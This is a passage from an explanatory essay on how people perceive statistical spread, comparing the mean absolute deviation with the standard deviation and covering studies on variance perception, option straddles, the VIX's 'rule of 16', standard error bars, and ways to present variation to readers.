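The idea that people naturally think in average deviations is easier to test, because researchers can ask them. Konovalova and Pachur (2021), in *The intuitive conceptualization and perception of variance*, showed 202 people ten numbers between 45 and 55 and asked what their variance meant to them. Most had studied no statistics beyond school, but only eight said they didn't know. Two raters grouped the answers by the idea of variance they expressed. The last column of the table applies each idea to the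 ten numbers.

| Idea of variance | Share of answers | For the ten numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between pairs of numbers | 24.5% | 4.1 on average |
| Deviation from the mean | 20.2% | MAD 2.7, SD 3.3 |
| Variety (how many different numbers there are) | 20.2% | 8 |
| Range | 15.3% | 10 |

The percentages refer to the 163 answers left after Konovalova and Pachur removed those on which the raters disagreed, so about 33 people described deviations from the mean. Some of them may not have had a plain average in mind. The most common idea, differences between pairs, is closer to Gini's mean difference than to the MAD. On this evidence, Gini's measure, though little known, is at least as likely as the MAD to be the intuitive one.

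The wording of the question probably affected the answers, though. The researchers told people that variance describes how much the numbers "differ from each other", which suggests comparing pairs of numbers. "Variance" also sounds like "variety", one of the words people most often associated with it. If the researchers had asked about the "standard deviation", more people might have mentioned deviations.

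People with more statistical education and better number skills were more likely to define variance as deviation from the mean. Konovalova and Pachur found no such clear link for the other three ideas. People may therefore learn to think in deviations from a mean rather than do so naturally. Alternatively, people who already think this way may be more likely to study statistics.

### How people judge a set of numbers

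People may not judge variance the way they describe it, so Konovalova and Pachur also ran three rating experiments with about 150 people each. Participants watched a series of numbers, each shown for 0.6 seconds, then rated the variance of the set from 0 to 100. In Studies 2a and 2b, the researchers designed the sets so that measures such as range and variety did not always rise and fall together. In Study 3, all the numbers came from the same normal distribution, and the sets differed only in size and by chance.

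The table shows how much of the variation in ratings each measure explains on its own. Part of every figure comes from differences between raters, because the models allow for some people giving higher ratings than others whatever they see.

| Measure | Study 2a | Study 2b | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variety | 47% | 49% | 38% |
| Range | 41% | 42% | 49% |
| Average difference between pairs | 36% | 30% | 44% |
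| Deviation from the mean | 26% | 20% | 45% |

Variety predicted the ratings best in Studies 2a and 2b, and range predicted them best in Study 3. Deviation from the mean, which is presumably the MAD, was second worst of seven measures in Studies 2a and 2b. It did much better in Study 3, roughly level with the pair differences but still behind the range. The instructions had even hinted at an average distance, because they said that a higher variance meant a higher average error when guessing numbers drawn from the set.

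Konovalova and Pachur think people may use range and variety because they are easy to keep track of. The range only requires remembering the lowest and highest numbers so far. Pair differences are harder to track, but people can take a short cut by comparing each number with the one before it, as several people in the survey described doing. This short cut also resembles the average step from one price to the next, which people responded to in Duxbury and Summers's price graphs.

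The experiments provide little evidence about whether people judge by the SD or the MAD. Deviation from the mean and variance had a correlation of between 0.93 and 0.95 in all three, so someone who judged by one would also appear to judge by the other. Variance predicted the ratings better than deviation from the mean did in Studies 2a and 2b, and very slightly worse in Study 3.

To separate the two measures, a study would need sets of numbers with the same MAD but different SDs. For example, one set could contain 30, 70, four 45s and four 55s, and the other two 30s, two 70s and six 50s. Both have a mean of 50, a range of 40 and a MAD of 8, but their SDs are 10 and 12.6. People who judge by average distance should find the sets equally variable, while people who give extra weight to large distances should rate the second set as more variable.

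### Do people give large deviations extra weight?

Beach and Scopp (1968) told participants that variance was the degree to which numbers cluster around their mean, which should have drawn their attention to deviations from the mean. Participants gave smaller deviations more weight than larger ones, as Konovalova and Le Mens (2018) report in *Learning Variability from Experience*.

The SD does the opposite, and the MAD weights all distances equally. All three possibilities fit into one formula, in which the power $p$ sets how much large distances count:

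$$S_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}|x_i - \bar{x}|^p\right)^{1/p}$$

This formula gives the SD when $p = 2$ and the MAD when $p = 1$. When $p$ is below 1, doubling a distance less than doubles its contribution to the sum. For the five temperature changes, the formula gives 14.1 degrees with $p = 2$, 10.8 with $p = 1$ and 8.6 with $p = 1/2$. Taken literally, Beach and Scopp's result means that people's intuitive measure has a $p$ below 1. The MAD is then closer to that measure than the SD is, but it still gives large deviations more weight than people do.

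Gauss had the opposite intuition about errors. According to David, he thought it better to make a small error twice than to make one twice as large, which is a reason to give large errors extra weight. But Gauss was judging how bad an error is, while Beach and Scopp's participants were judging how variable some numbers were. People may well see a set of numbers as only slightly variable and still care a great deal about its one extreme value.

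Beach and Scopp's result is hard to reconcile with the success of the range in the rating experiments. The range depends only on the two most extreme values, so anyone who judges by it ignores all the smaller deviations. Konovalova and Le Mens also mention a 1977 study in which extreme values were more noticeable than most others. People may weight deviations differently in different tasks, in which case no single $p$ would describe how they do it.

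The size of the numbers can also affect how variable they seem. Queen Mary University of London's *Difficulties in assessing variance, covariance, and correlation* gives an example from the psychologists Peterson and Beach. The top of a forest looks fairly smooth and a cluttered desk looks bumpy, although the treetops differ in height by far more than the objects on the desk. People seem to judge differences relative to the size of the things themselves. The SD and the MAD don't, since adding 1,000 to every value leaves both unchanged. Konovalova and Pachur found only mixed support for the effect. Sets with a higher mean got lower ratings in Study 2b, but not in the other two experiments.

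### Underestimating variability

There is also evidence that people perceive less variability than there is. Kareev, Arnon and Horwitz-Zeliger (2002), in *On the misperception of variability*, explain that people judge from small samples, which tend to vary less than the population they come from, and don't correct for this. Sensing the MAD instead of the SD would also lead people to underestimate the SD, since the MAD is smaller.

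In one of their five experiments, which Konovalova and Le Mens describe, participants looked at 28 paper cylinders that were coloured to different heights, with an SD of 1.96 cm. They then had to pick which of two more sets was more like the first. One was identical, and the other was either slightly more variable (2.11 cm) or slightly less (1.81 cm). People wrongly picked the less variable set more often than the more variable one, as if they remembered the original as less variable than it was.

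In another experiment, participants saw all 28 cylinders from one set but only seven from another. Most judged the second set less variable, although the two sets varied equally. Konovalova and Le Mens got a similar result with 303 people who saw 50 numbers from one bag and five from another. Between 53% and 70%, depending on the question, thought the first bag was more variable, although both bags had the same distribution. They were more likely to think so when the 50 numbers they saw varied more than the five.

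An SD calculated from a small sample can, on average, match the MAD of the whole distribution. If someone remembers four values of a normally distributed quantity and calculates their SD by dividing by four instead of three, the result averages $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about 0.80, times the true SD over many samples. This is exactly the distribution's MAD. An estimate 20% below the SD is therefore no evidence that a person thinks in average distances, because they could have squared the deviations but seen too few values.

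People don't always underestimate variability, either. Konovalova and Le Mens reanalysed a Dutch survey that asked people how ten characteristics, such as income and stress, were distributed across the country. Overall, 61% of the estimated distributions varied less than the real ones, but for level of education only 26% did.

### Overestimating spread in charts

With charts, people often err in the other direction. Newburger, Correll and Elmqvist (2023), in *Fitting Bell Curves to Data Distributions using Visualization*, showed 117 people charts of normally distributed data and asked them to fit a bell curve to each. On histograms, people usually made the curve too wide. Its SD was off by about 32% on average, counting errors in both directions as positive. Someone who set the curve's SD to the average distance from the mean would have made it 20% too narrow.

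Newburger and colleagues call this the "umbrella effect", because participants seemed to want the curve to cover all the data. One participant wrote, "I kept wanting to fit everything in under the bell curve". This is another sign that people look at the range. In 50 normally distributed values, the highest and lowest are typically about 4.5 SDs apart, and a bell curve with the correct SD is very low at those points.

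With boxplots, people made the opposite error: they made the curve too narrow, with an average error of 31%. A boxplot shows the middle half of the data as a box, with lines that extend further out. For normal data, the edge of the box is 0.67 SDs from the centre, so anyone who used that distance as the SD would be 33% too low. Many participants may have done this, although others may have been guided by the lines.

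The direction of the errors depended on which part of the data the chart made prominent. The data came from normal distributions in both cases, so if people had used a fixed mental measure of spread, their errors should have gone in the same direction.

### Is the mean absolute deviation the intuitive measure?

The claim that people naturally think in average deviations when they judge numbers and charts has little support. Only a fifth of those surveyed described variance as deviation from the mean, and in the rating experiments range or variety always predicted judgments better. Beach and Scopp's finding is the best evidence for Taleb's view. It counts against the idea that people square deviations, but it doesn't quite fit the MAD either.

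This doesn't refute Taleb's claim about the SD, because someone who reads "SD: 14 degrees" in a report usually has no data or chart to judge and must rely on what they remember about the term. If they remember being taught that it is the average distance from the mean, they will take it for the MAD, even if they would have looked at the range when judging the data themselves. Teaching and terminology are enough to explain this mistake.

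The MAD's advantage is that its short definition is correct. Students can calculate it from the phrase "the average distance from the mean," whereas a short definition of the SD is wrong unless it mentions the squaring. But Hicks and colleagues found with their biology students that a definition that is easy to state can still be hard to use.

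## How large is the resulting error, and in which direction does it run?

Mistaking the SD for the average deviation can make risk look too small or too large, depending on which figure a person starts with. Someone who takes a stock's average move for its SD underestimates the SD, as most respondents did in the 2007 survey, while someone who takes the SD for the average move expects the stock to move more on an ordinary day than it does. Taleb's claim about decisions concerns people who start from the SD, but the error he quantifies is an underestimate, which only people who start from the average move make.

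We can use the survey's stock to show the size of both errors. Its returns are normal with a mean of zero and its average daily move is 1%, so its SD is 1.25%.

### Taking the average move for the SD

Someone who thinks the stock's SD is 1% will see a 3% move as three SDs from the mean. In a normal distribution, a move at least that large has a probability of 0.27%, so they will expect one about every 370 trading days, or a year and a half. But 3% is 2.39 times the true SD, so the true probability is 1.67%, or one about every 60 trading days, which is roughly three months.

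| Size of move | Probability if the SD were 1% | True probability | Too low by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 1% | 31.7% | 42.5% | 1.3 |
| Over 2% | 4.6% | 11.1% | 2.4 |
| Over 3% | 0.27% | 1.67% | 6.2 |
| Over 4% | 0.006% | 0.14% | 22 |
| Over 5% | 0.00006% | 0.007% | 116 |

The SD is wrong by the same amount in every row, but the resulting error in the probability hardly matters for everyday moves and grows for larger ones, because the normal curve falls more and more steeply as you move away from the mean.

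A risk manager might want to know the daily loss that the stock will exceed on only one day in a hundred. For a normal distribution this is 2.33 SDs, which is 2.9% here. A manager who mistakenly used an SD of 1% would set the limit at 2.3%, and losses would exceed it on about three days in a hundred.

Correcting the SD doesn't make estimates of very large moves reliable, because real returns are rarely normal. Suppose the average move is still 1%, but returns follow a t distribution with three degrees of freedom. Moves of more than 3% then happen on 4.5% of days, and moves of more than 5% happen on one day in 85. The person who took 1% for the SD would expect a move of more than 5% on one day in 1.7 million, and someone with the right SD for normal returns would expect one on one day in 15,000. For moves this large, assuming a normal distribution causes a larger error than confusing the two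 measures.

### Taking the SD for the average move

A reader who mistakes the stock's SD of 1.25% for its average daily move overestimates that move by about a quarter. Over 100 days, the reader would expect the moves, ignoring direction, to add up to 125 percentage points, when the true total is about 100.

Like the risk manager, this reader can still judge large moves correctly by using 1.25% as the SD. A person who starts from the average move of 1% has the opposite problem, judging ordinary days correctly but extreme ones incorrectly.

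The reader would misjudge how often extreme moves happen only if they also converted the supposed average into an SD. Multiplying 1.25% by 1.253 gives 1.57%, which would imply moves of more than 3% on 5.6% of days, over three times the actual frequency. Few people are likely to make this mistake, since anyone who knows the conversion factor also knows that the two measures differ.

For normal returns, people who mistake an SD for the average move usually only overestimate the size of ordinary moves, by 25%. This can still cost them money if, for example, they pay too much for protection or avoid a fund they would have been happy to own. But the reverse mistake, taking an average move for an SD, is more dangerous for a risk manager because it makes large losses look rarer than they are.

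### 20%, 25% or 90%?

Goldstein and Taleb's paper puts the underestimation at 25% for normal returns, but the correct figure is about 20%. If the average move is 1%, the SD is about 1.25%, so someone who mistakes the average move for the SD underestimates the SD by 20%. The 25% figure applies to people who make the opposite mistake and overestimate the average move.

The difference between the two percentages grows with the SD/MAD ratio, which is higher when tails are fat.

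| SD/MAD ratio | Average move taken for the SD | SD taken for the average move |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 20% too low | 25% too high |
| 1.6 | 38% too low | 60% too high |
| 1.9 | 47% too low | 90% too high |
| 10 | 90% too low | 900% too high |

Goldstein and Taleb also claim that the underestimation can reach 90% in some fat-tailed markets. If they calculated this figure the same way as their 25%, the SD in those markets is 1.9 times the MAD. A t distribution with about 2.5 degrees of freedom has this ratio. Its tails are very fat, but not absurdly so for a market with occasional crashes.

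Taken literally, an underestimation of 90% means that the SD is ten times the MAD, which is hard to believe of any actively traded market. If a share's price didn't change on 251 of a year's 252 trading days and jumped on the other, the ratio would be only about 8. To reach 10, the price would have to stay the same for almost 400 trading days and then jump once.

Taleb's book makes it easier to take the 90% literally, because it changes the typical underestimation to "between 20 and 40%", which correctly measures the error as a share of the SD, but keeps the 90% in the next sentence. On that measure, a ratio of 1.9 gives an underestimation of 47%. Taleb doesn't name the markets, so readers can't check the ratio, but 1.9 is much closer than 10 to the ratios of 1.6 and 1.7 that he gives elsewhere for markets.

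### The price of a straddle

An at-the-money straddle combines a call option, which pays out if the share ends above its current price, with a put option, which pays out if it ends below. If the interest rate is zero, the straddle is worth the MAD of the share's future price, so option traders can read the average move from the straddle's price.

The first mathematical theory of option prices already contained this result. Schachermayer and Teichmann (2007), in *How close are the option pricing formulas of Bachelier and Black-Merton-Scholes?*, go through the work of Louis Bachelier, who assumed in 1900 that price changes are normal. If $\sigma$ is the SD of the price change over one year, an at-the-money call that runs for $T$ years is worth $\sigma\sqrt{T/2\pi}$. The put is worth the same, so the straddle costs

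$$2\sigma\sqrt{\frac{T}{2\pi}} = \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\sigma\sqrt{T} \approx 0.80\,\sigma\sqrt{T}$$

The factor of 0.80 is the normal distribution's MAD/SD ratio, and $\sigma\sqrt{T}$ is the SD over the life of the options. Bachelier used $\sigma/\sqrt{2\pi}$ as the unit of volatility instead of the SD, because multiplying it by $\sqrt{T}$ gives the price of an at-the-money option. He called this unit the coefficient of "nervousness" of a security, and it is exactly half the average absolute move over one year.

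The Black-Scholes model assumes that percentage changes, rather than dollar changes, are normal, but this makes little difference over short periods. Schachermayer and Teichmann show that Bachelier's price for an at-the-money option is too high by at most $\sigma^2 T/12$ as a share of the price, where $\sigma$ is now the volatility of percentage changes. For a one-year option on a share with a volatility of 20%, that is a third of one per cent. In *Hedging volatility risk*, Brenner, Ou and Zhang (2006) use the same factor of 0.80 and point out that the straddle's price is practically proportional to volatility. They add that this is strictly true only in the Black-Scholes model, and that other quantities can affect the price if volatility itself fluctuates.

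A trader can lose money on a straddle by confusing the measures in either direction. Someone who mistakes a $100 share's volatility of 20% for its average move would pay up to $20 for a one-year straddle worth about $16. Someone who sees the straddle trade at $16 and mistakes that for the SD would put the volatility at 16% instead of 20% and underestimate the chance of a crash.

*Equities webinar with Peter Garnry*, from the broker Saxo, comes close to the second of these errors. It offers two ways to calculate the "expected move" of a share or index. The first multiplies the price by the volatility and the square root of time. For the Dutch AEX index at 753.39, with a volatility of 13.86% and 42 days to go, this gives 35.42 points. The second uses the price of an at-the-money straddle, which Saxo calls less precise. But even with exact prices the two methods would give different results,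 because the first gives the SD and the second gives the average move. A fairly priced straddle on the AEX would cost about 28 points. The index should end within 35 points of its starting level about 68% of the time, and within 28 points 57 or 58% of the time.

CME Group (2024) gives the example of a straddle on Nasdaq-100 futures with a strike price of 20,550. Before fees, the buyer profits if the futures end more than 436 points from the strike price. If 436 points is a fair price and price changes are normally distributed, the SD is about 546 points and the buyer profits 42.5% of the time. A trader who mistook 436 points for the SD would expect to profit only 32% of the time. The buyer of a fairly priced straddle loses more often than not, but breaks even on average because the wins are larger than the losses.

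### A VIX of 16

The VIX, by contrast, is an SD. The exchange company Cboe calculates it from the prices of options on the S&P 500. In *What the VIX and VIX1D Indices Attempt to Measure*, Doar (2023) describes it as an annualised expectation of the index's SD over the next 30 days. The calculation uses options with many strike prices because, Brenner and colleagues explain, it aims to capture the second moment, the average squared return. Option prices therefore provide a version of both measures, the SD in the VIX and the MAD in the at-the-money straddle.

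Traders divide a yearly SD by 16 to get a daily one, and call this the "rule of 16". By this rule, a VIX of 16 means a daily SD of about 1%. If returns are normally distributed, the average daily move is about 0.8%. The broker TD Ameritrade correctly takes a VIX of 16 to imply a move of more than 1% on about a third of days.

The Options Industry Council's *Understanding the ‘Rule of 16’ in Plain Terms* (2025), an article meant to teach investors, is a clear recent example of the misreading that Taleb describes. It presents the rule as a simplified version of the SD, but then concludes that it "estimates expected average daily move". A reader who believes this will expect an average move of 1% when the VIX is at 16, which is 25% too high.

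Nasdaq Dorsey Wright's *Fear and Volatility* (2020) compares the rule with actual moves in the S&P 500 from 2004 to 2020. The VIX averaged 18.6, which implies a daily SD of 1.17%. The average daily move was about 0.76%, or 0.41 percentage points lower. If returns were normally distributed and the VIX accurate, the average move would have been 0.93%, so the difference between an SD and an average accounts for 0.24 of the 0.41 points.

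The rest probably comes from the VIX itself. Investors pay extra for options because options work like insurance, and this raises the index. *A Practitioner's Guide to Reading VIX* (Edwards and Preston, 2017) found that since 1990 the VIX had typically been 4 to 5 points higher than the volatility of the following 30 days. Subtracting 4.5 points from 18.6 and converting the result gives an average daily move of 0.71%, slightly below the actual figure.

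Nasdaq Dorsey Wright also found that the daily figure from the VIX was higher than the actual move on just over 80% of days, and concluded that the VIX tends to overestimate. The conclusion is right, but only the excess over 68% supports it, because even a perfect forecast of the SD would be higher than the actual move on 68% of days. That is the share of normal values within one SD of the mean. A VIX that was 4.5 points too high would raise the share to 81%, close to the share it found.

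"Daily move" can also mean the distance between the day's highest and lowest prices. On average this range was only 0.04 points larger than the VIX's daily figure under the rule of 16, but the match is largely a coincidence. In a simple random walk, the range averages 1.6 SDs, so an accurate SD would be well below it. The VIX came close because it was too high and because the range leaves out price changes between one day's close and the next day's opening.

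The difference between expected and actual volatility can be much larger than the difference between the SD and the MAD. In early October 2025, Cboe's *SPX® Options Jump to Record 74% Market Share* reported a VIX of 16.7% and actual S&P 500 volatility of 5.9%, the lowest in a year. The VIX implied a daily SD of 1.05%, while the actual average daily move had been about 0.3%, assuming roughly normal returns. An investor who mistook the 1.05% for the average move could have corrected it to 0.84%, but would still have expected moves almost three times as large as the recent ones.

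## What else do readers get wrong about reported spread, and what helps?

Mistaking an SD for a mean absolute deviation usually makes a figure wrong by about a quarter. Readers of research can make a much larger error by mistaking a standard error for an SD, because the two often differ by a factor of ten or more. People also sometimes pay little attention to spread. Researchers have run larger experiments on the last two errors than on the one Taleb describes, and have also tested ways to prevent them.

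### Mistaking a standard error for an SD

The standard error of a mean is the SD divided by the square root of the sample size, so it shrinks relative to the SD as the sample grows. Suppose players slide boulders across ice, and the distances are normally distributed with a mean of 100 metres and an SD of 15.3 metres.

| Slides measured | SD | Standard error of the mean | SD divided by standard error |
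|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 15.3 m | 3.06 m | 5 |
| 100 | 15.3 m | 1.53 m | 10 |
| 1,000 | 15.3 m | 0.48 m | 32 |
| 10,000 | 15.3 m | 0.15 m | 100 |

More data make the mean more certain but don't make the next slide easier to predict. About 45% of slides go further than 102 metres. Someone who measured 1,000 slides and mistook the standard error of 0.48 metres for the SD would expect a slide to go that far only about once in 56,000 slides.

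Charts make this mistake easy, because an error bar looks the same whichever measure it shows. *How Visualizing Inferential Uncertainty Can Mislead Readers About Treatment Effects* (Hofman, Goldstein and Hullman, 2020) cites a review of articles published in *Nature Methods* in 2012. The review found that 49% of the error bars showed standard errors, 42% showed SDs, and 5% had no explanation.

In experiments by Goldstein, the psychologist who ran the 2007 survey with Taleb, and his colleagues, participants imagined sliding a boulder against an equally skilled opponent for a prize of 250 "Ice Dollars". They could rent a special boulder that slides 104 metres on average instead of 100, with the same SD of 15.3 metres. The 4-metre difference is about a quarter of an SD, which is typical of effects in psychology and medicine. The special boulder raises the chance of winning from 50% to 57%, so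 it is worth 7% of the prize, or 17.5 Ice Dollars, to a player who cares only about average winnings.

All participants saw a chart of the two means with error bars, based on 1,000 slides of each boulder. Half saw 95% confidence intervals, which extend 1.96 standard errors either side of the mean. The others saw 95% prediction intervals, which extend 1.96 SDs either side and so cover about 95% of individual slides. The prediction intervals ran from about 70 to 130 metres and overlapped almost completely. The confidence intervals were less than two metres long and far apart.

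| | Average price offered | Average estimated chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Correct value | 17.5 | 57% |
| Prediction intervals (SDs) | 50 | 67% |
| Confidence intervals (standard errors) | 80 | 86% |

Both groups overestimated the special boulder, but the group that saw confidence intervals overestimated it by much more. The gap between the groups was 0.57 SDs for the price and 1.29 SDs for the chance of winning, which is very large for a change in how a chart displays the same data. These results come from the 1,743 participants who correctly put their chance of winning with the standard boulder at 50%. Hofman and colleagues got similar results when they included the other participants.

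Explaining the spread in words helped only partly. When the captions described both kinds of interval, one group still offered 72 Ice Dollars on average and the other 54. The gap between the groups' estimates of the chance of winning fell to 0.40 standard deviations.

### How complete is the confusion?

In a second experiment, participants also placed 100 balls in 20 columns to show how far they thought 100 slides would go. Hofman and colleagues could then calculate the SD that each person had in mind. People who had seen confidence intervals produced distributions with an average SD of about 11 metres, roughly 28% below the true value of 15.3. Anyone who fully mistook the standard error for the SD would have been 97% too low.

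An average can hide differences between people, though. Among those who saw confidence intervals, the most common estimate of the chance of winning was close to 100%. Someone who mistook the bars for the range of individual slides would give that estimate, because the bars don't overlap. Probably some participants made the mistake in full, while others knew that slides vary more than the bars showed.

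Experts make similar errors. In *An illusion of predictability in scientific results* (2023), Zhang, Heck and colleagues ran three randomised experiments with medical professionals, data scientists and university faculty. Participants who saw only how precisely a study had estimated its averages tended to overestimate treatment effects. Also showing how much individual outcomes varied made their judgments more accurate and, on average, did not change their other impressions of the research.

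Many researchers also confuse standard error bars with confidence intervals. In *Researchers misunderstand confidence intervals and standard error bars* (2005), 473 researchers who had published articles in psychology, neuroscience and medicine adjusted a chart until two means looked just significantly different. For large, independent samples with equal standard errors, the correct distance between the means is 2.77 standard errors ($1.96 \times \sqrt{2}$). At that distance, there is a gap between bars of one standard error, but 95% confidence intervals overlap by more than a quarter of their length. Many of the researchers did not adequately distinguish the two kinds of bar.

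### An effective treatment that harms three people in ten

A narrow confidence interval for an average benefit doesn't show how much individual responses vary. *A Pragmatic Framework for Bayesian Utility Magnitude-Based Decisions* (2025) gives the example of a trial that finds an average benefit of 0.25 with confidence limits of ±0.01. If individual responses are normally distributed with an SD of 0.50, zero is half an SD below the average, so the treatment harms 31% of people. For 18% of everyone treated, the harm is substantial. A 95% prediction interval for one person runs from −0.73 to 1.23, and the paper recommends reporting such an interval alongside the confidence interval for the mean.

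The SD that most trials report cannot show how many people a treatment harms. It measures how much people's outcomes differ, and much of that variation would exist without any treatment. If a drug lowered everyone's blood pressure by the same two points, patients would still have very different blood pressures, but the SD of their responses to the drug would be zero. To estimate the SD of responses, researchers need more than the usual comparison of two groups. For example, they might give each person both the drug and a placebo several times.

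Leaving out the spread can also affect how people judge social groups. Hofman and colleagues suspected that charts of averages might reinforce stereotypes by making it seem that every member of one group outdoes every member of another. *Dispersion vs Disparity* (2022) found that people who saw charts without error bars agreed more strongly than people who saw prediction intervals that personal traits explained the differences between groups.

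### Do people ignore spread?

People may see the spread and still make little use of it. In *Visual Comparison of Two Data Sets*, Kramer, Telfer and Towler (2017) showed each of 165 people one of seven graphs of the memory scores of 40 children. Half the children had drunk water and the other half a fictional product called Brain Juice. Each child's score appeared as a dot, and participants rated the improvement from 0 (none) to 9 (very large). The third column of the table gives Cohen's d, a common measure of effect size that divides the difference in means by the SD.

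| Difference in means | SD | Cohen's d | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 0.5 | 3.67 |
| 10 | 10 | 1 | 3.83 |
| 10 | 5 | 2 | 3.96 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 4 | 4.35 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.5 | 3.21 |
| 20 | 10 | 2 | 5.29 |
| 40 | 10 | 4 | 6.17 |

In the first four rows, the SD falls, raising Cohen's d from 0.5 to 4, but the average rating rises by only 0.7 points. When the difference in means grows from 5 to 40 with an SD of 10, d rises by the same amount, but the rating rises by 3 points. Kramer and colleagues concluded that only the difference in means predicted the ratings. However, with about 24 people per graph, the experiment was too small to rule out a modest effect of spread.

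It is also debatable whether these participants made a mistake. They were asked how large the improvement was, and a rise from 40 to 50 points is an improvement of 10 points whatever the spread. They were also asked, yes or no, whether the Brain Juice group had done better. Cohen's d predicted these answers better than the difference in means did, and a model with both the difference and the SD fitted best, though still weakly. So participants seem to have taken some account of the spread when the question made it relevant.

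In a second experiment, 33 students each rated 16 graphs that combined four differences in means with four SDs. This time both the difference and the SD influenced the ratings in the right direction. Readers can't tell from a single graph whether its dots are unusually scattered, but they can if they have others to compare it with. The same may be true of a printed SD. An investor who reads that a fund has a volatility of 15% may learn little until they see the figures for other funds.

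Earlier studies that Kramer and colleagues review had mixed results. Obrecht, Chapman and Gelman found in 2007 that people comparing two lists of numbers relied mainly on the averages and gave little weight to the SD. In a 2015 study by Saito, people even took a larger SD to mean a larger effect, when it means a smaller one. The investment experiments described earlier, in which volatility hardly changed how much people invested, fit the pattern of neglect.

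### Showing individual outcomes

The simplest remedy is to show how much individual results vary. Hofman and colleagues compared four kinds of chart in their second experiment, with 1,830 participants left after the same attention check. Two were the original charts. The third showed confidence intervals on an axis from 70 to 130 metres, which made the bars look tiny. The fourth was an animation that showed one random slide of each boulder at a time, at 2.5 frames per second, so viewers could estimate the chance of winning by noticing how often the special boulder went further.

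| Chart | Average price offered for the special boulder |
|---|---|
| Confidence intervals | 88 |
| Confidence intervals on a longer axis | 70 |
| Prediction intervals | 52 |
| Animation | 49 |

The longer axis lowered the price half as much as the prediction intervals did, but it hardly changed how much people thought the slides varied. The animation did no better than the prediction intervals, which are much easier to print.

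Prediction intervals did not make people's judgments fully accurate either. Some participants saw a better special boulder, which slid 116 metres on average, won 76% of the time and was worth 65 Ice Dollars. People who saw prediction intervals or the animation judged this boulder about right, while those who saw confidence intervals still overestimated it. But the true chance of winning was 19 percentage points higher than with the weaker boulder, and the more accurate groups raised their estimates by only 10 points. They may have been accurate about the better boulder partly because people tend to give answers around 70%. People who saw confidence intervals raised their estimates by only 3 points, partly because many of them were already close to 100%.

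*Improving statistical reporting in psychology*, a 2025 review, recommends showing variation by replacing bar charts with plots of every data point. These plots make it easier to find outliers or separate clusters, which neither an SD nor a mean absolute deviation (MAD) can reveal. There is less evidence that they help readers judge an effect. Kramer's participants saw every child's score and still rated the improvement mainly by the averages. Jaramillo and Rottman also point out, in *Can People Accurately Draw Statistical Inferences from Dot Plots?*, that it is unclear how well people can combine raw data in their heads.

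Showing many individual items can also make people overestimate the spread. In *Overestimation of variability in ensembles of color value and size*, people judged sets of circles to be more varied than they were, especially when the circles were very similar. The boulder players who saw prediction intervals or the animation also overestimated the spread slightly, drawing distributions with an average SD of about 17.5 metres instead of 15.3.

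Asking people to draw a whole distribution is useful for finding out what they believe, but it didn't correct the boulder players' beliefs. Their 100 balls implied a chance of winning close to the figure they had already given, and people who had seen confidence intervals still overestimated it more than the others. The players drew their distributions from memory, so the exercise gave them no new information. It might work better as a check before a decision, if people could compare their drawing with the real distribution.

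### Probabilities and familiar comparisons

Another approach is to turn the spread into something that readers already understand. The chance that a random member of one group scores higher than a random member of another is called the probability of superiority. If both groups are normal with the same SD, the addition rule for variances gives it directly. The difference between two independent scores has a mean of $\mu_1 - \mu_2$ and a variance of $\sigma^2 + \sigma^2 = 2\sigma^2$. The chance that this difference is above zero is

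$$P = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_1 - \mu_2}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right) = \Phi\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a normal distribution that lies less than $z$ SDs above its mean.

Kim, Hofman and Goldstein (2022), in *Putting scientific results in perspective*, use a study of green tea extract as an example. On average, cholesterol fell by 0.62 mmol/L more in people who took the extract than in those who did not, a figure that means little to most readers. Cohen's d was 0.42, so the probability of superiority is about 62%. They also compare the gap to the difference in height between American women aged 13 and 18, which is about as large relative to the spread.

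They tested such descriptions in four experiments with nearly 5,000 participants, again using the boulder game. People who read only about the difference in means overestimated the special boulder, and adding a confidence interval sometimes made this worse. Describing how much slides vary, giving the probability of superiority, and comparing the effect with familiar differences each reduced the overestimation substantially. The comparisons could work as well as the exact figures, so readers may not need to understand any measure of spread to get a reasonable idea of an effect's size.

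These descriptions are still rare. Kim and colleagues checked the 49 award-winning papers with quantitative experiments at CHI 2020, a conference on human-computer interaction. They found that 29 papers gave SDs in the text, but only eight reported an effect size of any kind. In charts, 14 papers used bars to show the precision of the mean, and 11 used them to show individual variation.

A probability of superiority can also be misread. In the boulder game, 57% is what a player needs to know, but in medicine a reader could easily take it for the share of patients who benefit. If a treatment improved every patient's score by a quarter of an SD, all of them would benefit, yet the probability of superiority would be only 57%, because it compares treated patients with different, untreated ones.

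### An effect size based on the MAD

Gorard, who generally prefers the MAD, has proposed using it for effect sizes too. His measure, A, divides the difference in means by the MAD instead of the SD. An A of 0.5 means the group means differ by half the average distance of a score from the mean. For normal data, A is about 1.25 times Cohen's d.

In *Introducing the mean absolute deviation ‘effect’ size*, Gorard tested A on the 1,656 simulated trials mentioned earlier. Every case had a "before" and an "after" score, both random numbers between 0 and 1, so there was no real effect. A and d were almost perfectly correlated, and each correlated above 0.99 with the plain difference in means.

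This agreement was almost inevitable. Every trial drew its scores from the same distribution, so the SD varied by only about 6% from trial to trial and the MAD by about 7%. Both effect sizes were therefore the difference in means divided by a nearly constant number. The simulation also contained no outliers or fat tails, which are the main reason to prefer the MAD.

A and d can give different comparisons when distributions have different shapes. Suppose pupils gain 5 points on each of two tests. Both tests have a MAD of 8, but the SD is 10 on the first and 12.6 on the second, which has more extreme scores. A, the gain divided by the MAD, is 0.63 for both tests, while d, the gain divided by the SD, is 0.50 for the first and 0.40 for the second. Someone who thinks a few extreme scores shouldn't make the same gain look smaller will prefer A.

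One drawback is that A is larger than d for the same data. The green tea result would go from 0.42 to about 0.53 if cholesterol levels were normally distributed. Readers used to Cohen's d might mistake the larger number for a stronger effect, and the boulder experiments suggest that people already overestimate the effects of treatments.

Gorard argues that the MAD is easier to understand, using the example of the whole numbers from 0 to 19, which have a MAD of exactly 5 and an SD of 5.77. But he did not test whether readers understand it better, and the boulder experiments did not compare the two measures. One reason for doubt is that some of the biology students could pick out the formula for the MAD but could not say what a value of zero meant.

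The boulder game could directly test whether the MAD is easier to understand than the SD. Researchers could tell half the players that slides have an SD of 15.3 metres, and the other half that slides differ from their mean by 12.2 metres on average. Both descriptions fit the same normal distribution, so if the MAD is easier, the second group's estimates of the chance of winning should be closer to 57%.

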